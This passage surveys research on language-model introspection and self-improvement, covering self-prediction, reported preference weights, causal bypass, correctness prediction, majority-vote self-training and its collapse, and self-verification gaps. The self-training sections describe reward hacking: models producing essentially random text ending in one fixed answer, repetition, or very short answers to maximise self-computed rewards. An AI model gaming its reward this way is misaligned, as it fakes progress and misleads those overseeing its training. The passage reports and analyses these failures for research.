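Li and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained models to predict how Qwen3-8B's answer to a multiple-choice question would change without a hint such as "Hint: A". Qwen got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 58.1%, while Qwen without this training scored 8.9%. In another task, the researchers replaced one of Qwen's activations with one from a different prompt, and the models had to predict the effect on Qwen's output. Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%. Neither task tested a close relative of Qwen as the outside predictor, so the results can't show whether Qwen did better because it has privileged access to itself or because Llama is less similar to it.

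A later experiment with a similar pair of models found no advantage for self-prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on counterfactual claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

Studies without such training are more favourable to introspection. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model tried to predict another's behaviour using an explanation. The predicted model's own explanations helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. However, none of the other models came from the predicted model's family, so the study does not rule out the similarity objection. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) also found that models without such training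 predicted themselves better than other models did (p = 0.021), but they compared each model with the average of its peers, which is an easier standard than its most similar peer.

### Reporting the reasons for a choice

Predicting an answer doesn't require knowing why one would give it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report the reasons for their choices. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each choosing between two options of one kind, such as condos or refrigerators. Every option had five attributes. For each character they drew five random weights ω₁ to ω₅ between −100 and +100, and the character preferred whichever option had the larger total

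ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + ... + ω₅o₅

where oᵢ is the option's normalised value on attribute i. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini trained on 50 choices by each character but never saw the weights.

Plunkett and colleagues used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported and learned weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models' reports had almost no correlation with the learned weights (0.10 and −0.01), so general knowledge of what people like can't explain the higher correlations.

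They then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the weights before this training and about 55% after it, based on the squared correlations. Plunkett and colleagues cite correlations of up to about 0.80 for people reporting their own weights.

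The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers had not instilled. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is good evidence that the training generalised to other choices, but weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the weights were no longer random and an outsider might also have guessed them. The models may also have learned a convention, such as using a negative weight when a lower price is better. Plunkett and colleagues did not compare the models with outsiders, and they say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training the models to choose in a certain way may have separately taught them to describe themselves that way.

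In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked inside Qwen3 models for a connection between choices and reports. Partway through training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the instilled weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its actual preferences. Later in training these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, though the model was never trained to report. Smaller models learned to choose well without learning to report accurately. The 14-billion-parameter model reported much more accurately when training could change only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which suggests that the preferences need to be stored early enough for later layers to put them into words.

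Atkinson and colleagues then measured how far choosing and reporting depended on the same learned components. The average similarity was 0.34 in 32 models that reported accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not. This is some evidence that accurate reports draw on what drives the choices. But all the accurate models were built on the later version of the 32-billion-parameter model and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier version, so other differences between the versions may have contributed to the gap.

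### Accurate reports that bypass the state

A report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. One disputed example is a model's report of its sampling temperature. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Gemini usually denied having a temperature setting when asked directly, and sometimes responded as if the question were about body temperature. It answered accurately when given more guidance and one of its own sentences to consider.

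Song and colleagues, who proposed the thermometer example, had four models judge the temperature used to generate their own sentences and one another's. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, models generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the actual setting. Another model could infer the temperature from the same text just as accurately.

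Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where researchers compute a label from a model's activations, show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Simple classifiers given only the representations of the input words, before any layer had processed them, matched or outperformed the models. In one test, the label described how strongly a model favoured a known fact (Paris is the capital of France) over a false claim in the prompt (Rome is). Gemma-3-27B chose the right label 48% of the time, while a classifier given only "France" and "Rome" was right 57% of the time.

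Another kind of experiment does give the model private information. Researchers inject a vector representing some concept into a model's activations and ask whether the model notices. Someone reading the conversation can't see the injection. Claude models sometimes noticed it. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, and nothing was injected. The four open-weight models they tested often reported an injection in these trials too, so the models may have noticed only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues could not run this control on the Claude models from the original study.

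*In-Context Neurofeedback* tested whether models can control their internal states, rather than whether they can report them. A model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score computed from its activations, so it could raise the score only by changing something internal. The effects were small and inconsistent across four models and three datasets, and on a sentiment task the activations drifted in the same direction even when the scores were random.

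The most direct test of introspection is to change an internal state and see whether the report changes with it. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report values such as one neuron's activation at a given word. After ordinary fine-tuning on correct values, the reports were accurate on new text. Tang and colleagues then replaced the neuron's value with a random one as the model ran. For neurons in late layers, the reports followed the new value no better than chance, except at the last word before the question. The models had learned to estimate the usual value from other signals that accompany it, which Tang and colleagues call causal bypass. Reports on some neurons in the second layer did follow the new values, with correlations of up to 0.86.

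Their remedy is to include such replacements in training. The model minimises

w · (error on natural values) + (1 − w) · (error on replaced values) + β · (drift)

where w sets the balance between the two kinds of error, and the last term keeps the model's ordinary next-word predictions close to the original ones. A model can no longer do well by estimating the natural value, because the replaced value is random. The reports then followed the replacements much better and remained accurate on natural values, with the largest gains over ordinary fine-tuning on unfamiliar text such as Bengali. The ability did not extend to neurons or layers outside the training set. Tang and colleagues don't claim that the models represent these states as their own, which Singh and colleagues would also require.

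Critique training resembles the ordinary fine-tuning in this experiment in that it rewards a model for the right verdict or the right words, however the model arrives at them. A critique can therefore correctly identify a faulty step without containing information about what caused the model to write that step.

### Knowing whether one's own answer is right

Knowing whether one's own answer is correct is the form of self-knowledge closest to a critic's verdict. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's correctness on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen predicted both models' correctness more accurately than Llama did. They attribute this to Qwen knowing more of the right answers, which mattered more than whether a model was judging its own answers.

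To remove this advantage, they repeated the test with only the questions. Llama predicted its own successes and failures with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU correctly and always predicting success would have done about as well. Xiao and colleagues report similar results for other models and for predictors without training.

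They also trained one Qwen3-8B predictor on the records of eight models, including its own. It judged Qwen3-8B's answers with 83.4% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for a Qwen3-8B predictor trained only on its own record. On Phi-3-mini, which was not in its training data, it reached 80.0%, compared with 78.7% for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's record. The comparison doesn't test privileged access, because all these predictors started as Qwen3-8B and the eight-model predictor had more records to learn from. It shows that much of the skill carries over from one model to another. The skill carried over less well to a new set of questions, TriviaQA, where the eight-model predictor's confidence was too unreliable to use without adjustment.

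Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, offer a reason why outsiders predict a model's correctness so well. Models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, so how difficult a question is for one model is a good guide to how difficult it is for another. They trained classifiers to predict a model's correctness from its own internal representation of a question or from another model's, and found no difference on standard tests. On questions where the models disagreed, the model's own representations were better for factual knowledge, but they gave no comparable advantage for mathematics at any layer. The factual advantage makes sense if models differ in which facts they have memorised.

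*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, early in a model's reasoning, its internal states added little to predictions of correctness across different questions when those predictions already accounted for each question's difficulty. The states could still help separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question, which a critic has to do. In both studies, though, the researchers built a classifier to read the internal states, so a model may contain such information without being able to use it in a critique.

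### What critique training has improved

Training can improve introspection in the broad sense, as Wu and Raghunathan's experiments and those on reinforcement learning from text feedback show most clearly. But neither these studies nor the one on RL2F tested introspection in the strict sense, because none compared the trained model with another equally capable model trained on the same critiques of the same attempts.

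Wu and Raghunathan came close to that comparison while studying something else. On hard mathematics, their model scored only one point higher with its own trained critiques than with those of a trained critic half its size. The smaller critic's lower ability could explain the whole difference, so the result gives no evidence that the model benefited from criticising itself.

A proper test would train two models on critiques of the first model's attempts, then train both on critiques of the second's, and include a close relative of each. It should also report results separately for the problems on which the models differ, since problems that are hard for both can hide any advantage a model has in critiquing its own attempts. If a close relative did as well as the model itself, better self-critique would be a reading skill, not introspection, and another model could supply it.

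A critic of mathematics may need only the written text, because the faulty step is usually on the page. Models even catch more inserted errors when the text appears to be someone else's, an effect called the self-correction blind spot. Privileged access to its own internal states would be more useful to a model when the text leaves out the evidence. For instance, when a model states a date, nothing in the sentence shows whether it remembered the date or guessed it.

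## Training on the model's own majority answer

Every training method described so far has used outside information at some stage, such as an answer key, reference solutions or experts' marks. The second of the two questions is how much a model can improve without any of these. In the simplest such method, the model answers each problem several times, without writing critiques, and is then trained as if its most frequent answer were correct.

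Two groups applied this idea to reinforcement learning in 2025. Zuo and colleagues called their version test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), because the model trains on the unlabelled problems of the test itself. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same reward on large training sets as well. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, March 2026) is a much broader study. Yuxin Zuo, the first author of the TTRL paper, helped lead it, so its criticisms come partly from one of the method's inventors. The language models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and were well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

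For each problem, the model writes several solutions (32 in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, usually 8 in He and colleagues'). A program extracts the final answers and finds the most frequent one, which is called the majority answer even though it can have far less than half the votes. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it gives that answer and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning uses these rewards as if they came from an answer key.

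The method relies on the model's most common answer being right more often than a single answer. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many different answers. The most common answer will nearly always be the right one, and training can make the model give it every time. But if 40% of the solutions share one mistake and only 30% are right, the same procedure trains the model to make that mistake.

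### How a round of training multiplies the odds

He and colleagues analyse training on a single problem. Let π_old be the model's distribution over solutions at the start of a round, and r(y) the reward for solution y. The ideal result of the round is the distribution π that maximises

E_π[r(y)] − β · D(π, π_old)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, E_π[log π(y) − log π_old(y)], and β is the strength of the pull towards the old model. To find the maximum, define

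π*(y) = π_old(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · D(π, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best distribution. Since the reward is 1 for solutions with the majority answer and 0 for the rest, the round multiplies the weight of the former by e^(1/β) and leaves the latter alone. If p is the total probability of the majority answer, then

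p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

With β = 1, each round multiplies the majority answer's odds by about 2.72. A majority answer that starts at 40% rises to about 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so this happens whether the majority is right or wrong. If the majority is wrong, a correct answer that starts at 30% falls to about 18%, 8% and 3%.

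The model approaches certainty only if π_old is reset to the current model in every round. If the pull were always towards the original model, the majority answer in the example would reach 64% and stay there. In practice the pull is too weak to matter. The default training in He et al. has none, and when they add one they set β to 0.005, which would allow a single round to multiply the odds by about 10⁸⁷. Real training is gradual because each round takes only a small step towards the optimum. The formula is therefore a guide to the direction of training but not to its speed.

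### The convergence theorem

He and colleagues prove that the probability of the majority answer converges to 1 under two assumptions. The most frequent answer must stay the same in every round, and every update must cover at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to that round's optimum. In the long run, each round then multiplies the remaining probability of all other answers by at most

1 − η · (1 − e^(−1/β))

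The theorem in the main text is slightly too strong. It assumes only that the majority answer's probability rises in every round, but a rising probability can level off below 100%, as in 50%, 60%, 65%, 67.5%, approaching 70%. It also gives the rate as e^(−1/β), which holds only if every update reaches the optimum. The proof in the appendix makes this stricter assumption.

Training moves the model toward a version of the original in which every solution that does not reach the majority answer is removed and the probabilities of the rest are scaled up. This is pure sharpening, since training adds no solutions that the original model could not already write.

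To test the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 solutions per vote. On each problem, the majority answer stayed the same throughout, and its probability rose from between 7% and 15% to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. A stable majority is less safe to assume in an ordinary run, which uses 8 solutions per vote. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the less likely answer still wins about 29% of those votes, counting half of the ties as wins.

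If the assumptions hold for every problem, the model ends up as accurate on its training problems as its original majority vote. That is usually more accurate than its single answers were, so by the theorem accuracy should rise and then level off, but the experimental results were worse.

### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of competition mathematics and tested it on three others. For two of the training sets, the majority reward worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the third, DAPO, which has 17,398 mostly harder problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy reached with true answers, and then fell sharply. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate on all three test sets as it had been before training.

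As accuracy fell, the model's own reward jumped. Shafayat and colleagues read its outputs and found essentially random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This maximizes the reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always matches its own majority. The same thing happened on the easier MATH problems after more than two passes through them.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO. Early in training, rewarding the majority answer worked as well as or better than rewarding the true answer on three competition tests. They then varied the sampling temperature, the number of solutions per vote, the pull towards the original model and the number of problems per weight update. When the model updated its weights after every problem, using rewards from votes among an earlier version's solutions, it collapsed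 within 20 steps. Using more solutions per vote also made the model collapse sooner. With 32 solutions per problem it collapsed within 180 steps, with 16 it collapsed within 220, and with 8 it lasted the whole pass through the data. Even with the most stable combination of settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

Shafayat et al.'s run peaked before it had seen all the DAPO problems once, so the two studies differ widely in how long the gains lasted. The models explain part of the difference. He et al. compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with a version that had trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. By step 200, the first was rewarding almost only wrong answers, while the second's rewards still agreed with the answer key more than 80% of the time. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40. Larger models were not reliably more stable, since Qwen3-4B collapsed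 well before Qwen3-1.7B.

He and colleagues suggest using the timing of this collapse to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary RLVR. They define a model's collapse step as the point at which fewer than 1% of its rewards agree with the answer key. Across seven models, those that collapsed later gained more from RLVR, and measuring the collapse took about a fifth of the computation of a full RLVR run. The measure requires correct answers, since the collapse step is defined by agreement with the answer key, although the paper claims it doesn't.

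The practical remedy for collapse is to stop training before accuracy falls, which also requires known answers. Shafayat and colleagues show that accuracy peaks at nearly the same step on different tests, so an experimenter can decide when to stop by tracking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers. They use 1% of DAPO, or about 174 problems. The training signal still comes from the model alone, since the known answers are used only to decide when to stop.

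### Five ways to reward confidence

A majority vote is one of several rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. The other rewards that He and colleagues tested use the probabilities the model assigns to tokens and don't require comparing final answers. The researchers tuned the settings for each reward separately.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
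| Majority vote | Giving the most frequent answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | Next-token probabilities concentrated on few tokens | Repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | High average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |
| Probability | High product of the probabilities of the tokens written | Very short answers |

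The last reward favours short answers because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 20 tokens has a probability of about 12%, and one of 200 tokens has a probability of less than one in a billion. The two entropy rewards avoid this problem by using averages, but they favour repetition. A phrase that the model has already written several times is very easy to predict, so repeating it raises the average.

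He and colleagues call collapse inevitable for rewards of this kind, but in their experiments self-certainty stayed stable for every number of solutions they tried, and with a pull towards the original model it did not collapse during the run. It also improved the model less than the other rewards did at their best. Their general argument that such rewards lead to sharpening doesn't fully cover self-certainty, because a solution can earn high self-certainty without being one of the model's more probable ones.

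### Training on one problem at a time

To see whether early gains come from correcting errors, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems for 100 steps. They used the trajectory-level entropy reward, not the majority vote. In 22 cases, the model's preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model only became more confident in it. Two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

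Those three cases depended on which of the eight sampled solutions the model was most confident in. For the two problems that improved, that solution was usually right, even though the model's preferred answer, which it produces by always taking the most likely next token, was wrong. For the problem that got worse, the solution the model was most confident in switched between right and wrong.

They then chose six problems on which the most confident solution was mostly wrong and trained a fresh copy of the model on each. All six copies became more confident in a wrong answer, but they also began to solve two other problems that the original model got wrong. A larger experiment used 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 training steps, the majority answer to every training problem was wrong, but accuracy on two competition tests had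 improved.

Training on a wrong answer can help on other problems because it changes how the model answers in general. If it makes the model favour its most confident solutions on every problem, results will improve where those solutions are right and worsen where they are wrong. Both test problems were favourable cases. They had improved when the model trained on them directly, and its most confident solution to each was already usually right.

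A base model, which has only learned to continue text, may also improve for reasons unrelated to confidence. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes early gains from such rewards to learning the right output format. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) notes that even random rewards can help some base models. He and colleagues don't report a run with random rewards on the same 32 problems, which would have shown how much of the gain came from sharpening.

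### Why small sets of problems are safer

He et al. trained the same model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, all of the 512-problem runs collapsed and none of the 32-problem runs did.

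In these runs, the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Shafayat and colleagues found the same stability when training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon has nothing left to learn from a small set. Once all its solutions to a problem agree, they earn equal rewards and the problem no longer changes the model. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the votes are split, and training on each of them pushes the model further towards consistency.

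He and colleagues offer a related explanation, that training on a small set changes the model's behaviour only locally. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057 after 600 steps with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. The difference is in the expected direction, but they measured it on the training problems, so it is weak evidence of how the model's behaviour changed elsewhere.

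This stability makes the method better suited to adapting a model to a particular small test than to general training. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of the AMC 2023 competition, accuracy rose and stayed up, both on those problems and on AIME 2024. The benefit is smaller when compared with simply taking a vote. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, a vote among 32 answers was only somewhat more accurate after such training than before. Under the one-problem theorem, there would be no improvement in this comparison, because training would not change the majority answers. The gain was larger on larger tests, which suggests that training on some problems changed the majority answer to others.

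### Collapse through what the problems share

If problems never influenced one another, each would settle on its own majority answer, and nothing would lead a model to give the same answer to all of them. Ding's paper, published in October 2026, starts from this gap in the theory and treats collapse as the result of a competition between what is specific to each problem and what all problems share.

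In Ding's model, N problems each have two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of + on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λ · v

where u_i belongs to that problem alone, v is shared by all problems, and λ is the strength of the sharing. In a language model, v could be a preference for a particular number or for short answers. With votes among three samples, and p as the probability of +, the average push that a problem receives from its own vote is

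F = p · (1 − p) · (2p − 1)

This is zero at p = 50% and otherwise points towards the answer the model already prefers. If η is the step size, training changes the log-odds at the rate

(η/N) · F(z_i) + η · λ² · (average of F over all problems)

The first term, the sharpening on one problem, shrinks as N grows because each problem then takes part in a smaller share of the updates. The second term doesn't shrink, because every update changes v.

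If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, their pushes on v cancel. This balance is unstable while the preferred answers are below about 79%, because the push F grows with confidence up to that point and then weakens. For example, if the preferred answers are at 60% and chance moves every problem slightly towards +, the problems that lean towards + push harder and those that lean towards − push less hard. The net push towards + increases the imbalance. Above 79%, the same shift produces a net push towards −, so the imbalance fades.

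The outcome depends on whether the problems become confident in their separate answers before the shared preference overwhelms them. Since more problems mean slower sharpening of each, there is a critical number of problems,

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F_max / F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial chance imbalance, a is the initial confidence in log-odds, and F_max is the largest value of F. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial preference of about 62%, the threshold was 536 problems. Below it, accuracy stayed near its starting value of 80%. Above it, the model's reward went to almost 1 and accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. Models that started above 79% confidence never collapsed, however many problems they trained on.

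Under this account, the convergence theorem applies only when problems have little influence on one another. Above the critical number, the shared preference changes the majority answer on about half the problems, which the theorem assumes cannot happen. The account is also consistent with the finding that training on wrongly answered problems can help with others. Ding adds a second kind of sharing, in which making the model more confident on one problem makes it more confident in its existing answers to the rest. This kind protects against collapse and, if it is strong enough, prevents it however many problems there are.

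Shafayat and colleagues' attempts to prevent collapse fit Ding's theory fairly well. The theory predicts that training is safer on problems where the model is confident. When they trained on the third of DAPO where the original model's votes were most one-sided, the model kept improving over three passes and ended up about as good as one trained on all of DAPO with true answers. In another run, they used the original model's majority answers as fixed labels throughout. Training became much more stable and worked about as well as the usual method had at its best. With fixed labels, a model that gives one answer to everything earns a reward only where that answer happens to match. But fixed labels don't always prevent collapse. When He and colleagues made 1,024 updates from a single batch of solutions and votes, accuracy on all three tests fell to zero.

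One of He and colleagues' results is harder to reconcile with the theory. In Ding's simulations of the training algorithm they used, the critical number rose from 548 problems with 3 samples per vote to 1,557 with 16. In the language model, more samples per vote brought collapse sooner, and a run with 8 samples outlasted runs with 16 and 32 on the same data. The critical number is measured in problems and the time to collapse in steps, but the theory would still not predict this result.

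Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models. The task was to determine whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. Ding trained the network briefly on correct labels, then on its own majority votes. In one version, the network's design cancelled anything that would push all answers the same way, and none of 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared preference back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that the shared preference causes the collapse in this network.

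The theory was much less successful at predicting which runs would collapse. Predictions based on the network before training were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One network should have been almost completely safe by the theory's measure, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Part of the reason is that training changes how strongly the problems influence one another, which the theory treats as fixed.

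A remedy derived from the theory also failed. Ding rewarded the network for balancing its answers between + and − across problems. The network stopped giving the same answer to everything, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it learned another rule unrelated to the sums. A check for repeated answers would therefore miss some collapses. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the theory is a plausible but not directly confirmed explanation of what He and colleagues observed.

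### A reward from checking the answer

He and colleagues contrast these rewards with one that makes the model check its work. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 4, 6 and 9 and a target of 30, one solution is 4 × 9 − 6. Finding an expression can take many attempts, while checking one takes a little arithmetic, so the task has a large generation-verification gap.

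The model wrote an expression and then, in response to a second prompt, checked whether the expression used each number exactly once and equalled the target. Its verdict was the reward. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. Both became more accurate with this reward than with trajectory-level entropy. Around step 200, the verdicts became less reliable as the model found expressions that it wrongly accepted. The verdicts later became more reliable again, and the share of correct solutions rose throughout.

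The recovery is the important result, because with the other rewards the collapse had begun with a fall in reliability. But agreement between the verdicts and the truth settled only somewhat above 50%, and a model that solves more than half the puzzles could also reach that level by accepting every solution. The rise in correct solutions is better evidence that the verdicts were useful, since a model learns nothing from a reward that is the same for every solution.

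The result also depended on whether the model could follow the checking instructions. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B improved with only one of two checking prompts, the one that spelled out each step and told the model not to look for its own solution. The instruction-tuned version improved with both, from above 60% to above 80%.

He et al. class this as an external reward, but the model still makes the judgment, and a calculator would make it more accurately. Unlike a vote, this method has the model do a separate computation whose result can contradict its answer, as when Gemini simulated its own plans in the planning experiments. The comparison omits majority voting, which was among the slowest rewards to fail in mathematics, and covers only one kind of puzzle, whose rules fit into a short prompt.

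## Training on the model's own judgement of its work

On the Countdown puzzles, models learned more from checking their own answers than from being rewarded for confidence in them. In a similar method without reinforcement learning, the model answers many questions, judges each answer and trains only on the ones it accepts. Whether this helps depends on how much better the accepted answers are than the model's usual answers.

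### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, express this difference as a formula. Let J(f) be the average quality of the outputs of a model f, such as the share of its answers that are right. A judge g, which can be the same model, gives each output a score û_g, and a function w turns that score into a weight. The generation-verification gap is

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

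where f[w(û_g)] is the original model with its answers to each question reweighted. If the model keeps the answers it accepts and drops the rest, the weights are simply 1 and 0.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers to a question are right, and it accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.32 / 0.62 ≈ 51.6%

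so the gap is 11.6 points. If the model accepts 80% of both, the share stays at 40% and there is no gain. If it accepts 70% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, the share falls to 34.1%, and training on the accepted answers would probably make the model worse. Filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. A judge can therefore miss many errors and still be useful, provided it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

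The formula compares answers to the same question, so a judge that can only tell easy questions from hard ones has no gap. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right on easy questions and 20% on equally many hard ones. The judge accepts every answer to an easy question and a random quarter of the answers to a hard one. Filtering raises the share of right answers from 50% to 68%, but the accepted answers to any given question are no more likely to be right than they were before filtering.

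### Which models and tasks have a gap

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models that are now old, and had a model judge each answer once. The table shows the gap in percentage points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, for Qwen-2 models that scored answers from 1 to 10. The diagonal shows the results for models judging their own answers.

| Model writing the answers | Judged by 0.5B | Judged by 1.5B | Judged by 7B | Judged by 72B |
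|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7B | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

The gap grew with the size of the judge and mostly shrank with the size of the writer, since the errors that larger writers still made were harder to detect. The largest model could improve the smallest model's accuracy by 21.6 points but its own by only 2.3. The judges' leniency may have contributed to the small gaps, since every model gave 10 out of 10 more often than any other score.

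Song and colleagues also divide each question's gap by how far the model's score on that question falls short of perfect, because a strong model has fewer errors left to remove. With some ways of judging, this relative gap rose steadily with pre-training compute. They write that almost no method gave the smallest models a positive gap, although their comparison shows small positive gaps for Qwen-2 0.5B.

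The task mattered at least as much as the model. On trivia questions, Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly, but their gaps were all below one point. To check a remembered fact, a model mostly has to remember it again. Checking a four-by-four sudoku only requires looking for repeated digits. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of these puzzles, and filtering raised its accuracy by 17 points. The models of up to 7 billion parameters had no meaningful gap on sudoku, which suggests they could not carry out even this simple check.

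### Filtering one's own training data

The strongest positive result comes from Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*. They gave small Qwen3 models, which had already been through post-training, about 53,000 mathematics questions, 26,000 science questions and 9,000 programming questions, all without answers. For each question, the model wrote eight solutions and put each through three checks:

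1. It guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real question.
2. It looked for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It judged whether the solution was complete and correct.

The model repeated each check five times, and a single failure ruled the solution out. It then trained on the first accepted solution to each question. The table shows how Qwen3-4B's accuracy changed, in points, averaged over two tests in each subject.

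| Training data | Mathematics | Science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions, unfiltered | +2.4 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| Solutions that passed one simple check | +4.9 | – | – |
| Solutions that passed all three checks | +8.4 | +5.6 | +4.2 |

The abstract reports larger gains, such as 16.7 points in mathematics, because it adds together the gains on the two tests. Filtering turned a loss into a gain in programming, but more than half of the gain in science came without it. Some of that unfiltered gain may come from tidier answers, since Lee and Liang discarded malformed and unfinished solutions before training. Tidier answers could also explain why the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved on GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question. Its score rose from 16.7%, below chance, to 26.4%, about chance.

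The size of the gain in mathematics is uncertain. On AIME 2026, the chosen settings added 10.0 points, while the eight other combinations of solutions per question and repeated checks added between 1.0 and 4.7. The chosen settings also did best on separate validation tests, so Lee and Liang had grounds for choosing them beyond the test score. But they report only one training run per setting, so part of the extra gain could still be luck. They also used validation tests with known answers to choose which version of each model to keep, so the process relied on a little outside information.

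They compared training with using the same checks only at test time. Qwen3-4B started at 59.3% on AIME 2026 and 39.3% on HMMT, another mathematics contest. With up to 168 calls to the model per problem, the checks raised these scores to 68.0% and 45.3%. After training, the model reached 69.3% and 46.0% with a single answer. It could then roughly match its earlier search-and-check scores in one attempt, as one would expect if it learned to write the kind of answer it accepts.

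### Right answers that a model does not pick

Even with a positive gap, a model can fail to pick many of the right answers it writes. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had GPT-5.4-mini write eight answers to each of 86 AIME problems. At least one answer was right on 54.7% of the problems, but the model picked a right one on only 41.9%. Jain calls this shortfall a "self-verification cliff" and describes it as a ceiling on how far a model can improve itself.

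The cliff measures the part of the possible gain that the model's judgement misses, and the generation-verification gap measures the part it achieves. Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of its headroom, so choosing among its own answers helped but missed most of the possible gain. If headroom means the distance from the accuracy of an average answer to 54.7%, an average answer was right about 35% of the time, and the model's choices added about seven points.

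Jain also argues that the cliff widens as models become more capable, because it was larger for the better of the two models tested. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the other model, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered a larger share of its headroom, 43%. Accuracy was 3.5 points higher than with self-selection when a stronger model from another family chose the answers, and 2.3 points lower when a weaker one did. These differences amount to three and two of the 86 problems, though their direction agrees with the Qwen-2 results.

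### The model's own labels against an answer key

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much worse a model performs when it is trained on its own verdicts instead of an answer key. They trained Gemma 3 models on Knights and Knaves puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight.

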